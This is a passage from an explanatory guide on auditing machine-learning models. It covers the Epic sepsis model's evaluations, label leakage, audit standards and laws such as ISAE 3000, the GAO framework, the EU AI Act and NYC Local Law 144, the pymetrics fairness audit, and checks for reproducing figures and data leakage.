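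Epic argued more convincingly that, among patients whom doctors were slow to treat, the model would probably have identified 183 who might otherwise have been missed. Wong, Otles and colleagues cite the same 183 as a weakness because they are only 7 percent of the sepsis cases. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of these patients. A hospital might accept that ratio if each alert took a minute to check, but probably not if each one led to a course of antibiotics.

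Kamran and colleagues then tested whether the model flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team evaluated the model three times, each time with a different cut-off for which predictions counted.

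| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

About 4.9 percent of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so a precision of 5 percent is no better than choosing patients at random. All three rows are calculated correctly, but only the last measures how well the model warns a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

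The likely cause is *label leakage*, where information about the outcome gets into the model's inputs. The model's predictors included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the inputs may unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicions.

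Leakage doesn't account for the whole drop. Early in a stay there is less data of any kind, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The method may also have lowered both models' AUCs, because the team used the highest score in each stay, and patients who never developed sepsis may have had more hours to reach a high one. Still, the Epic model also did poorly when Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested it in two county emergency departments for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). It caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

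### What changed in the second version

*Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that by June 2022 Epic was saying the 2021 study did not reflect its updated model, which had produced timelier alerts and fewer false positives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 came out in November 2022. Hospitals can train this version on their own patients. Its label changed from a billing code to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

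The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites. For predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the site. The main objection to version 1 therefore no longer holds at these hospitals.

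False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, precision was between 13 and 26 percent. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded people who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients were 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 percent.

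The new label still depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, a suspected infection means that someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If every doctor overlooks a patient's sepsis, the patient is labeled as not having it, and a correct alert is counted as a false alarm. Because the model was running live, an alert could also prompt the orders that then confirmed it. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

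Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham health system and compared its scores with three established definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Precision at a balanced threshold | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
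| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A salesperson could truthfully quote an AUC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model on the same patients, depending on which definition of sepsis they used. The SEP-1 definition gives the highest AUC but not the highest precision, partly because it counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3.

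Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of predictions before treatment, and concluded that performance did not fall significantly. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, and an auditor should ask why. A summary measure of precision also rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so this restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing.

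Even after fixing the definition of sepsis, evaluators have to decide what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston. Using each patient's peak score, they got an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each correct one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, they got an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each correct one.

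The change of unit probably doesn't explain everything, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the model's score didn't benefit from most sepsis starting soon after arrival. A nurse who has to answer every alert needs the hourly false-alarm figure, while a hospital drawing up a daily watchlist might reasonably use the per-patient figure.

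### When is a proxy good enough?

If auditors rejected every proxy, developers would have very little left to predict. The true outcome may come too late. The housing office, for example, would have to wait a year and then trace families who had moved away. The outcome may also be too rare to train a model on, or nobody may observe it at all, as with evictions that would have happened without a phone call. Wong, Currey and colleagues regard physician review as the standard for judging automated sepsis labels, but physicians could hardly have reviewed all 227,091 encounters. Although the Sepsis-3 label is imperfect, the model Epic trained on it beat version 1 at all four health systems.

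Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how much evidence a proxy needs, but the standard should be higher when the stakes are high. They add that evidence from one context may not hold in another. They list several kinds of evidence, most of which an auditor can use to assess a label.

One is *convergent validity*, or agreement with a measure that people already have reason to trust. The housing office could phone a few hundred former tenants and compare their answers with the court records. The sample has to be big enough and include enough people with the outcome. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random patient records to confirm their data queries and sepsis definitions. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 8 percent, and a simple random sample of that size would contain only about one case of sepsis. A check this small can catch a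 broken query, but it can't measure how often the label is wrong.

An auditor should also compare the proxy with the better measure within each group, among people with similar scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Good agreement on average is not enough. Sicker patients generally cost more, and a hospital could have cited that correlation to defend the cost label, but the relationship between cost and illness differed by race.

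*Discriminant validity* means that the score does not simply track something else. The first Epic model's score tracked the doctor's suspicion. An auditor can check for this kind of problem by removing every prediction made after the user would already have acted, and by asking which inputs come from the user's own decisions. If the tool is already in use, the auditor should also find out whether its alerts affect the label. The cleanest way to rule that out is a silent trial, in which the tool runs but users don't see its alerts.

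When several proxies are defensible, the developer can train or test a model on each and compare who is selected. If the selections are nearly the same, the choice of proxy matters little. In the care-management study, the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, so the hospital needed to be able to explain to the patients who lost places why it preferred cost.

The hardest evidence to get is that improving the proxy improves the real outcome. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of an alert that used the Epic model. The odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 percent, but the study identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases. If a hospital with 100 recorded cases and 20 deaths also records 50 mild cases with no deaths, its death rate falls from 20 to 13 percent although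 the same number of people die. The housing office could be misled in a similar way if landlords responded to its calls by pressing tenants to leave without going to court. Filings would then fall while families kept losing their homes.

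## What counts as a reasonable definition of quality?

An auditor who thinks the housing office is counting the wrong thing needs a *criterion* to support the objection. A criterion is a benchmark from outside the dispute that both sides can read, so the auditor isn't just setting a personal opinion against the developers' view. Accountants, public audit institutions, lawmakers and bank supervisors have all written criteria that apply to models. Some of these give an auditor grounds to reject a badly chosen metric, while others only allow the objection that nobody wrote the metric down.

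### Suitable criteria in assurance work

Accounting firms give opinions on things other than accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. For this work they follow ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Before accepting a job, the auditor has to check that the criteria are *suitable*, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. When a developer hires an auditor to confirm that a model meets the developer's definition of quality, that definition is the criterion, so it must meet all five requirements.

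The housing office's definition requires a sensitivity of at least 85 percent, and its model scores 90. A *relevant* criterion gives its intended users information that helps them make a decision. Sensitivity for the whole list could help a manager planning a mailing, but not one whose caseworkers can make only 150 calls.

A *complete* criterion leaves out nothing that could reasonably change the users' decision. The office's definition leaves out false alarms and differences between districts.

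*Reliable* here means only that different auditors who measure the same thing in similar circumstances should get about the same answer. Suppose landlords later withdrew 40 of the 100 filings, and the model had flagged all 40 households. An auditor who counts the withdrawn filings gets 90 out of 100, which passes, while one who leaves them out gets 50 out of 60, or 83 percent, which fails. Unless the definition specifies whether to count withdrawn filings, the verdict depends on who does the audit.

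The developers set the threshold, and lowering it can never reduce sensitivity. If they flagged all 10,000 households, sensitivity would be 100 percent. A measure that the auditee can raise at will is hardly *neutral*, unless the definition also limits the number of flags. The figure is also not *understandable* if the manager takes "90 percent" to mean that nine out of ten calls will reach a family facing a filing, when the true share is 15.4 percent.

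Better wording could fix the problems with withdrawn filings and the misleading percentage. The other problems require a different metric, such as the number of the 150 highest-scoring households that have filings, broken down by district. An auditor could still object that many families lose their homes without a filing. That objection also concerns relevance and completeness, so the five words apply to the choice of outcome as well as the formula.

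Under the standard, an auditor who discovers partway through an engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one. Criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if the result would mislead the intended users. Auditors presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise.

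The weak point is the phrase "intended users". If these are the manager and the vendor, a definition can pass all five tests without helping any tenants. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* partly addresses this by requiring public criteria, which tenants or their lawyers could at least read. According to the summary of the procedure by Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, the auditor sets the scope, checks the auditee's documents against the requirements, verifies the evidence, publishes a report and issues a certificate. The auditor does not review the requirements themselves at any of these steps.

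### The five-country white paper

Public auditors can usually choose their own criteria, but Brand and colleagues note that no standard requirements exist for AI audits in the public sector. Several audit institutions have therefore written their own guidance.

The best-known joint effort is *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, which the audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published in November 2020. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, describes it in its *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed white paper on the subject. The joint paper contains a catalogue of audit questions, and an accompanying tool lets auditors compile a questionnaire for a particular case.

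Two of its risk factors, developers' narrow focus on numeric metrics and the gap between developers and the people who own the model, affect how quality is defined. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) lists another: public bodies often lack the skills to build models, so they rely on commercial suppliers and may take on a model without understanding how to maintain it or keep it lawful. Such a body will probably also accept the supplier's idea of a good model.

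Beckstrom, who was chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, explains the white paper in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. He suggests opening with a question that needs no technical knowledge: "Is there a clear goal on the desired achievement?" If the housing office answers "to predict filings", the auditor can ask why it wants to predict them. Beckstrom also suggests training and testing other models for comparison. This helps an auditor judge the comparator, since a model shown only to beat random selection may be no better than a list of tenants two months behind on rent.

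The five institutions have since worked with Brazil's audit office on a newer catalogue and helper tool. According to the NAO, the catalogue covers topics from governance and data to evaluation before deployment and monitoring in live use. It turns the risks into checklists for each stage, partly so that audits don't surprise public bodies. But a team can tick a box marked "metric selected" without having a good reason for its choice.

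### GAO's questions about metrics

The most useful questions for challenging a metric are in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in June 2021 after a forum of experts and 34 interviews. Its performance chapter has nine practices, four for the components of an AI system and five for the system as a whole. Each practice comes with questions to consider and instructions on what to collect and review and whom to interview.

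GAO says that metrics should be "precise, consistent, and reproducible". The housing office's sensitivity figure could meet all three criteria and still be the wrong measure for phone calls, so the questions are more useful to an auditor than the criteria.

| GAO's question | A worrying answer at the housing office |
|---|---|
| "What is the justification for the metrics selected?" | The software reports sensitivity by default |
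| "Who is responsible for developing the performance metrics?" | The vendor, and no caseworker saw them |
| "To what extent do the metrics provide accurate and useful measure of performance?" | The figure is accurate, but nobody uses it to plan calls |
| "To what extent are the metrics consistent with goals, objectives, and constraints?" | The goal is to reach families, and the metric ignores the 150-call limit |
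| "To what extent is the output of each component appropriate for the operational context?" | The model produces an unranked list of 585 names |

"Constraints" may be the most valuable word in the table. Although a team can nearly always defend sensitivity as serving the goal of finding families, it can't claim that a list nobody has time to finish respects the limit on staff. GAO also tells auditors to collect assessments of how work is divided between people and the AI system, so they should learn about the 150 calls even if the developers never mention them.

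For the system as a whole, GAO repeats most of these questions and adds ethical and compliance considerations to the one about constraints. It also tests fit directly, by telling the auditor to review documents to see whether the metrics are "appropriate for the use case".

Other chapters cover the rest of the quality definition. GAO asks whether the organisation has defined its risk tolerance, which affects the pass mark and the weights on errors. For the comparator, it tells auditors to find out whether the system works better than the conventional approach. For the test population, it repeats its forum's warning that a system which succeeds in one region may do poorly in another because the people or conditions differ. GAO also asks whether the stated goals are a balanced set of priorities, so an auditor need not accept the goal of predicting filings just because the office wrote it down.

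However, the framework has no rule for what counts as a good justification. Suppose the developers reply that they chose sensitivity because missing a family is the worst error. This is a serious reason, and the auditor can't rebut it just by asking GAO's questions. The auditor has to show, with evidence from the office, that caseworkers would miss more families with this list than with a shorter, ranked one.

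### The Dutch and Norwegian frameworks

The Netherlands Court of Audit published its own framework in January 2021, covering governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* explains that the framework applies to simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning. The Court called on the government to turn the framework into practical quality requirements because the existing requirements were not concrete enough. A revised version followed in 2024. Brand and colleagues find it very detailed but criticise it for not covering human rights in general and for mixing bias with other matters under "model and data".

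When the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) applied the framework to nine government algorithms, three met all the basic requirements. Many of the failures concerned who could access the system or who was responsible for what, but one directly concerned quality. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs and could not independently verify that the algorithm judged them correctly. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

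The office could not know whether the algorithm worked well, so it could not defend any definition of a good result. The finding doesn't show that the algorithm worked badly. The minister responsible for digitisation acknowledged shortcomings and promised to work on them with the agencies.

Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combined the white paper's questions with the Dutch ones and used them on four AI systems. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* asks whether the organisation has "an agreed and documented policy on quality and performance objectives". It also asks whether the quality of the model has been documented with metrics or other indicators. The housing developers could answer yes to both by handing over a page with the 85 percent pass mark and the 90 percent result.

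Some of Riksrevisjonen's other questions are harder to answer with paperwork. It asks whether the development data are "representative of the application for which the algorithm is used" and whether the application "achieved the intended purposes". It also asks, "Did you benchmark the performance of your model against any alternative methods/models?" For purchased systems, it adds, "Which performance metrics are obtained from the supplier?"

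An overall score can hide a low rating on an important question. Riksrevisjonen rates each question low, medium or high, counts these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and calculates a percentage for each ethical principle. Thirteen of the questions on robustness and security apply to a system built in-house. A system rated low on achieving its purpose but high on the other 12, which include backups, logging and access, would score 92 percent. Riksrevisjonen recognises that not every requirement matters equally for every system. It calls the result an "activity level" and accepts that a low rating may sometimes be enough. The term is fair, but anyone who wants to know whether the model suits its job should read the individual answers.

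None of these frameworks relies much on the people the model affects to choose the metric. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of question cards, suggests working with those people to find an appropriate measure of success. In the housing case, tenants could probably have explained in one meeting that many families leave after the landlord's first letter.

### The EU AI Act

GAO's questions reflect good practice. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a poor choice of metric can also break the law if the system is high-risk. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on essential public benefits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the Act as one of the frameworks that make AI systems open to independent assessment by requiring documents, risk assessments and governance structures.

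Several provisions deal with metrics. They apply to the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | Test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that are appropriate to the intended purpose |
| Article 13 | Include in the instructions the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups |
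| Article 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and declare the level and the metrics in the instructions |
| Annex IV | Describe in the technical file how appropriate the performance metrics are for the specific system |

Article 9 is the strongest of these because it legally requires providers to choose a metric before seeing the results, and to choose one that fits the system's purpose. Annex IV then requires them to explain their choice in writing, so an auditor can dispute the reasoning. A file that reported a sensitivity of 90 percent without explaining why that metric was chosen would be incomplete, even if the figure were correct.

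But the Act measures fit against the *intended purpose*, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The housing model's sensitivity target would look appropriate if the provider had written "identifies households at risk of an eviction filing", but not if it had written "selects 150 households for a telephone call". A vague purpose makes almost any metric easier to defend, so an auditor should compare the declared purpose with the actual use before discussing the metric. An organisation that uses the system has to follow the instructions and monitor how it works, but the provider remains responsible for justifying the metric.

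Article 15 doesn't set a number for "appropriate" either, and it leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Brand and colleagues point out that a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out that assessment itself. Authorities can demand the technical file later, so the first outside challenge to the metric may come only after people have begun using the system.

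Under the original text, these duties were to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. An auditor needs to check the current consolidated text before accusing a provider of breaking these articles. Until the articles apply to a system, they are only a good description of what a careful provider would do.

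### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors start from how the bank itself uses a model. The Federal Reserve set out the principle of effective challenge in its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and kept it in the guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in 2026.

Under the 2011 guidance, validators examined whether a model's design was sound, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with what happened. The choice of test depended on the model's purpose. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts defaults with a high AUC. The bank first uses it to decide which applicants to investigate, and later to set interest rates. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same whether the model predicted each borrower's true risk or twice that risk. For a $10,000 loan on which the bank loses half the money in a default, a true risk of 4 percent means an expected loss of $200. A model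 that doubled the risk would put it at 8 percent and the loss at $400. Validators could rely on AUC when the bank was choosing whom to investigate, but if they relied on it for setting rates, they would approve a model that overcharges every borrower.

A validator with real influence could stop the second use until the developers had tested calibration. This check is stronger than the AI Act's in one respect, because the validator looks at how the bank actually uses the model rather than at the purpose a vendor declared. But it is also weaker, because the guidance is not enforceable and the validator usually works for the bank.

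### ISO/IEC standards

International technical standards can make a quality definition more precise, but they leave much of the choice to the organisation. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) sets out methods for measuring how well machine-learning classifiers perform, so an auditor can use it to criticise a badly run or badly reported test. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) defines quality characteristics for AI systems, including functional suitability, which covers whether the functions help people do the task at hand. That is the right concept for an auditor to use, but the standard doesn't set a value that a housing model has to reach.

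ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. One of its controls is to define and document measures for verifying and validating an AI system, with criteria for their use. The housing developers could comply by recording the 85 percent target and the procedure for testing it. A certificate would show that the organisation has a process for choosing and checking metrics, but not that this metric suits the office.

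### New York City's fixed metric

New York City took the choice of how to define quality away from developers and auditors. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

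The city's rules set out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 180 of 600 men and 96 of 400 women, the selection rates are 30 and 24 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.80. Any competent auditor with the same records should get the same number. An employer cannot choose a measure of fairness that flatters it, and candidates can compare employers. The ratio is therefore much more reliable than a vague promise to treat people fairly.

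The impact ratio does not measure how well the tool chooses employees. An employer that chose candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1. The ratio also leaves out age and disability, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer whose audit shows 0.5 may still use the tool under Local Law 144 if it publishes the result, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

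Tools that give each candidate a score also pose a problem, because the auditor has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and the employer may not use that cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The auditor correctly reports an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 18 men and 2 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

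An auditor who noticed this could mention it, but would still have to report the ratio at the median. The auditor can question the records and leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but cannot replace the metric. ISAE 3000 would not offer much support, since auditors presume that criteria set by law are suitable. This example provides good evidence against that presumption, but only for someone who wants to know who gets an interview.

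In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall within its scope. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt because a recruiter was involved.

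Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors had trouble getting data, people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the narrow definition of a covered tool left companies to work out what the law meant in practice.

The state comptroller's December 2025 audit of enforcement supports the point about scope. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

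These findings suggest that a fixed formula doesn't remove discretion. In New York, the important choice became whether the law applied to an employer, rather than which metric to use, and the employer made that choice before any auditor was involved. But the findings are mainly about coverage and enforcement, so they don't prove that fixing a metric is a mistake. A law with a fixed ratio and a broad, clear scope might work much better.

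### Which standards test fit?

Several of these standards let an auditor object to a metric that doesn't suit the use, but they differ on whose use counts and what happens after the objection.

| Standard | Does it test fit or documentation? | If the metric is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | Fit, for the intended users | The auditor may withdraw or must modify the conclusion |
| GAO framework | Fit, for the organisation's goals, constraints and use case | The auditor can report a finding and recommend a change |
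| US bank guidance | Fit, for what the bank does with the model | The validator presses for a change or a limit on use |
| EU AI Act | Fit, for the purpose the provider declares, plus documentation | The provider may be breaking the law once the duties apply |
| Norwegian framework | Mostly documentation of the metric, with separate questions on purpose and data | One or more ratings fall, perhaps with little effect on the total |
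| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documentation of measures and criteria | The organisation may still keep its certificate |
| Local Law 144 | Neither, because the city chose the metric | The employer publishes the ratio and may carry on |

The Dutch framework is harder to place in a single row because the Court's published findings deal more with an agency's control over its algorithm than with its choice of metric. The passport case shows that control still matters here, because an agency cannot tell whether a vendor's metric suits its work if it cannot check the vendor's results.

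Documentation requirements also help auditors. Once the housing developers have written down why they chose sensitivity, an auditor can test that reason against evidence from the office. Otherwise, the developers could change their explanation each time the auditor challenged it.

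## How do auditors check which definition was used and whether the figures are right?

An auditor has to establish that the developers measured sensitivity and that it was 90 percent before judging whether sensitivity suits the housing office. Schwarz (2025), in *Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine*, takes three steps for this from the five-country white paper. The auditor reads the documentation, inspects the data and code, and then reproduces the training, testing and performance figures. The last step can take months, so it makes sense to look for contradictions in the documentation first.

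### Tracing the definition

Several people usually handle a quality definition, and each may change it slightly. The auditor might find four versions at the housing office.

| Where the auditor looks | What counts as success there |
|---|---|
| The office's original requirements | Find at least 85 percent of tenants who are about to lose their homes |
| The contract | Sensitivity of at least 85 percent for eviction filings within twelve months |
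| The test code | Sensitivity for filings within six months |
| The report to the manager | "The model is 90 percent accurate" |

Suppose 60 of the 100 filings came in the first six months and the model flagged 54 of them, which gives the reported 90 percent. If it flagged only 28 of the 40 later filings, its sensitivity under the contract is 82 percent and it fails. The arithmetic is correct, but the reported figure covers the wrong period. A programmer may understandably have chosen six months because the latest court records were incomplete, but the office had agreed to twelve. The report to the manager also wrongly calls sensitivity accuracy.

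The auditor should recalculate the figure as the contract defines it and list every difference between the versions, because the people who signed the contract have probably never seen the code.

Published research can also contain figures that seem to conflict. Schwarz audited a sepsis model that Moor and colleagues published in 2023, which warns doctors about intensive-care patients and draws on four US and European hospital databases. Moor's team adjusted the share of sepsis cases to be equal across the databases, but Schwarz quotes this share as 18.8 percent from the main paper and 17 percent from its supplement. The two numbers may describe different stages of the work. The difference matters because precision depends on the base rate, which here is the share of sepsis cases. The published precision of 31.8 percent, at a sensitivity of 80 percent and a base rate of 18.8 percent, implies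 a false positive rate of about 40 percent. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate but a base rate of 17 percent, precision would be 29.2 percent.

### Does the code apply the stated rule? The pymetrics audit

Some quality definitions are rules that every model must pass, so the auditor has to check the program that applies the rule. The startup pymetrics screened job applicants by having them play twelve short games and comparing their play with that of the employer's best staff. It told customers that all its models met the four-fifths rule, the federal guideline that the impact ratio should be at least 0.8. In summer 2020, researchers from Northeastern University tested this claim. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes what the researchers could see and how they kept their independence.

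Pymetrics gave the researchers internal manuals, source code and eight notebooks, which are files that combine a data scientist's code with its results. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed client work, but only one of the seven included the full data. The company selected the notebooks, five of them at random from the previous six months. The researchers worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided. They later watched one of its data scientists build and deploy a model, to check that the code they had read was the code the company used.

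pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the researchers had received all the money before they delivered their findings. They didn't tell the company in advance which tests they would run. They could publish unfavourable results, as long as they first gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a paper Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues wrote with pymetrics staff, describes an audit of the company's check for biased models. The auditors first read the code that calculated the impact ratio for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, and found no errors. They then tried to get a biased model past the check by imagining a dishonest client, who might supply data from a single demographic group, or have one employee play the games 50 times and submit the results with 50 invented performance records. In every attempt, the code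 either removed the bias or failed to find a compliant model and stopped. The check covered both of the company's usual cut-offs, the 50th percentile of scores for "recommended" and the 70th for "highly recommended".

The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the check and uploading a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also found that the method for filling in missing game results affected demographic groups differently, but not enough to change the outcome of the fairness tests. Overall, they concluded that pymetrics had passed.

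The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question whether the four-fifths rule was the right measure, so their verdict does not establish that it was. They had also agreed not to test combinations of sex and race. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a model recommends 60 of the White men, 40 of the White women, 40 of the Black men and 60 of the Black women. Men and women are both selected at a rate of 50 percent, and so are Black and White applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0. But White women and Black men have a ratio of only 0.67 compared with the other two groups. The combined ratios that New York's rules later required would have revealed this kind of disparity.

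Wilson and colleagues give fair reasons for the narrow scope. US regulators had proposed the rule and the ratio, and computer scientists were not qualified to judge whether the games measured anything relevant to a job. They state these limits openly, but an employer who took "passed" to mean that the games pick good employees would be mistaken, since nobody had tested that.

### Recalculating the figure

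When the definition is a metric, the simplest check is to recount the true positives, false positives and misses. To do this, the auditor asks for a file with one row per test case, giving its identifier, label, score and the resulting decision.

The count can match and still be wrong if rows are missing. Suppose the housing developers' file contains 100 filings, of which the model flagged 90, but the court lists 112 for the same tenants and year. The other 12 were left out of the file because their addresses didn't match. The model's sensitivity is 91 percent if it flagged all 12 of those households and 80 percent if it flagged none. The pass mark is 85 percent, so the auditor can't confirm the result until someone traces the missing households.

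Without case-level predictions, an auditor may have to retrain the model. Schwarz did this for the sepsis model, using the team's public code and the same four databases. The figures below are for the best-performing type of model, tested on databases it was not trained on.

| Measure | Published | Schwarz's rerun (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.761 | 0.717 (0.693 to 0.740) |
| Precision at 80 percent sensitivity | 31.8% | 28.3% (24.5 to 32.0) |
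| False alarms per correct alarm | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 1.7 hours | No meaningful value |

Schwarz concludes that the rerun reproduced the magnitude of the published results. This is fair for precision, because the published figure lies just inside the interval. The published AUC lies above it, so the retrained model is probably a little worse. Schwarz thinks this is probably because the rerun left out the final tuning.

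The warning time is a bigger problem, because a doctor can only use an alert that comes early enough. Every rerun gave a median warning time of zero hours for all four types of model. Schwarz suspects a programming error but didn't find it, so the published 1.7 hours remains unconfirmed.

The attempt also shows that an auditor can still have a lot of work to do when the code is public. The team's files didn't specify which version of a data-loading package to use, and the current version crashed. Schwarz learned the right version in an informal conversation. Other scripts referred to the outcome by a column name that the exported data no longer used. The simplest model, a logistic regression, didn't reach a solution for three of the four databases, even after running for more than 13 days.

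Even the documentary part of the audit involved judgement. Schwarz and a second auditor separately rated the project on 30 questions, using three levels from "not addressed" to "fully addressed". Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.51, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. One of their largest disagreements was over whether the team had checked that the model met its specification and its users' needs. Schwarz thought it had, while the second auditor found extensive technical testing but no formal process for checking those needs.

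### Separating training data from test data

*Data leakage* occurs when information that the model would not have in real use gets into its training or testing. One form is the label leakage in Epic's first sepsis model, whose inputs included doctors' own orders. Another is overlap between the training and test cases, which can let a model score well on cases it has memorized.

Suppose 50 of the 100 households with filings also appear in the housing model's training data, perhaps because the landlord's files have a separate row for each month. If the model flags all 50 of these and 40 of the other 50, the reported sensitivity is 90 percent, but the sensitivity for households outside the training data is only 80 percent, which fails.

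An auditor can find households that appear in both the training and test data by matching identifiers. Looking for identical rows is not enough, because one household's March and April records will differ. The developer may also need to keep all records from the same building or landlord on one side of the split. Dates need checking too, since a model that learned from this year's filings should not be tested on last year's. Another common mistake is to calculate the averages used to scale data or fill in missing values from all cases, before splitting them.

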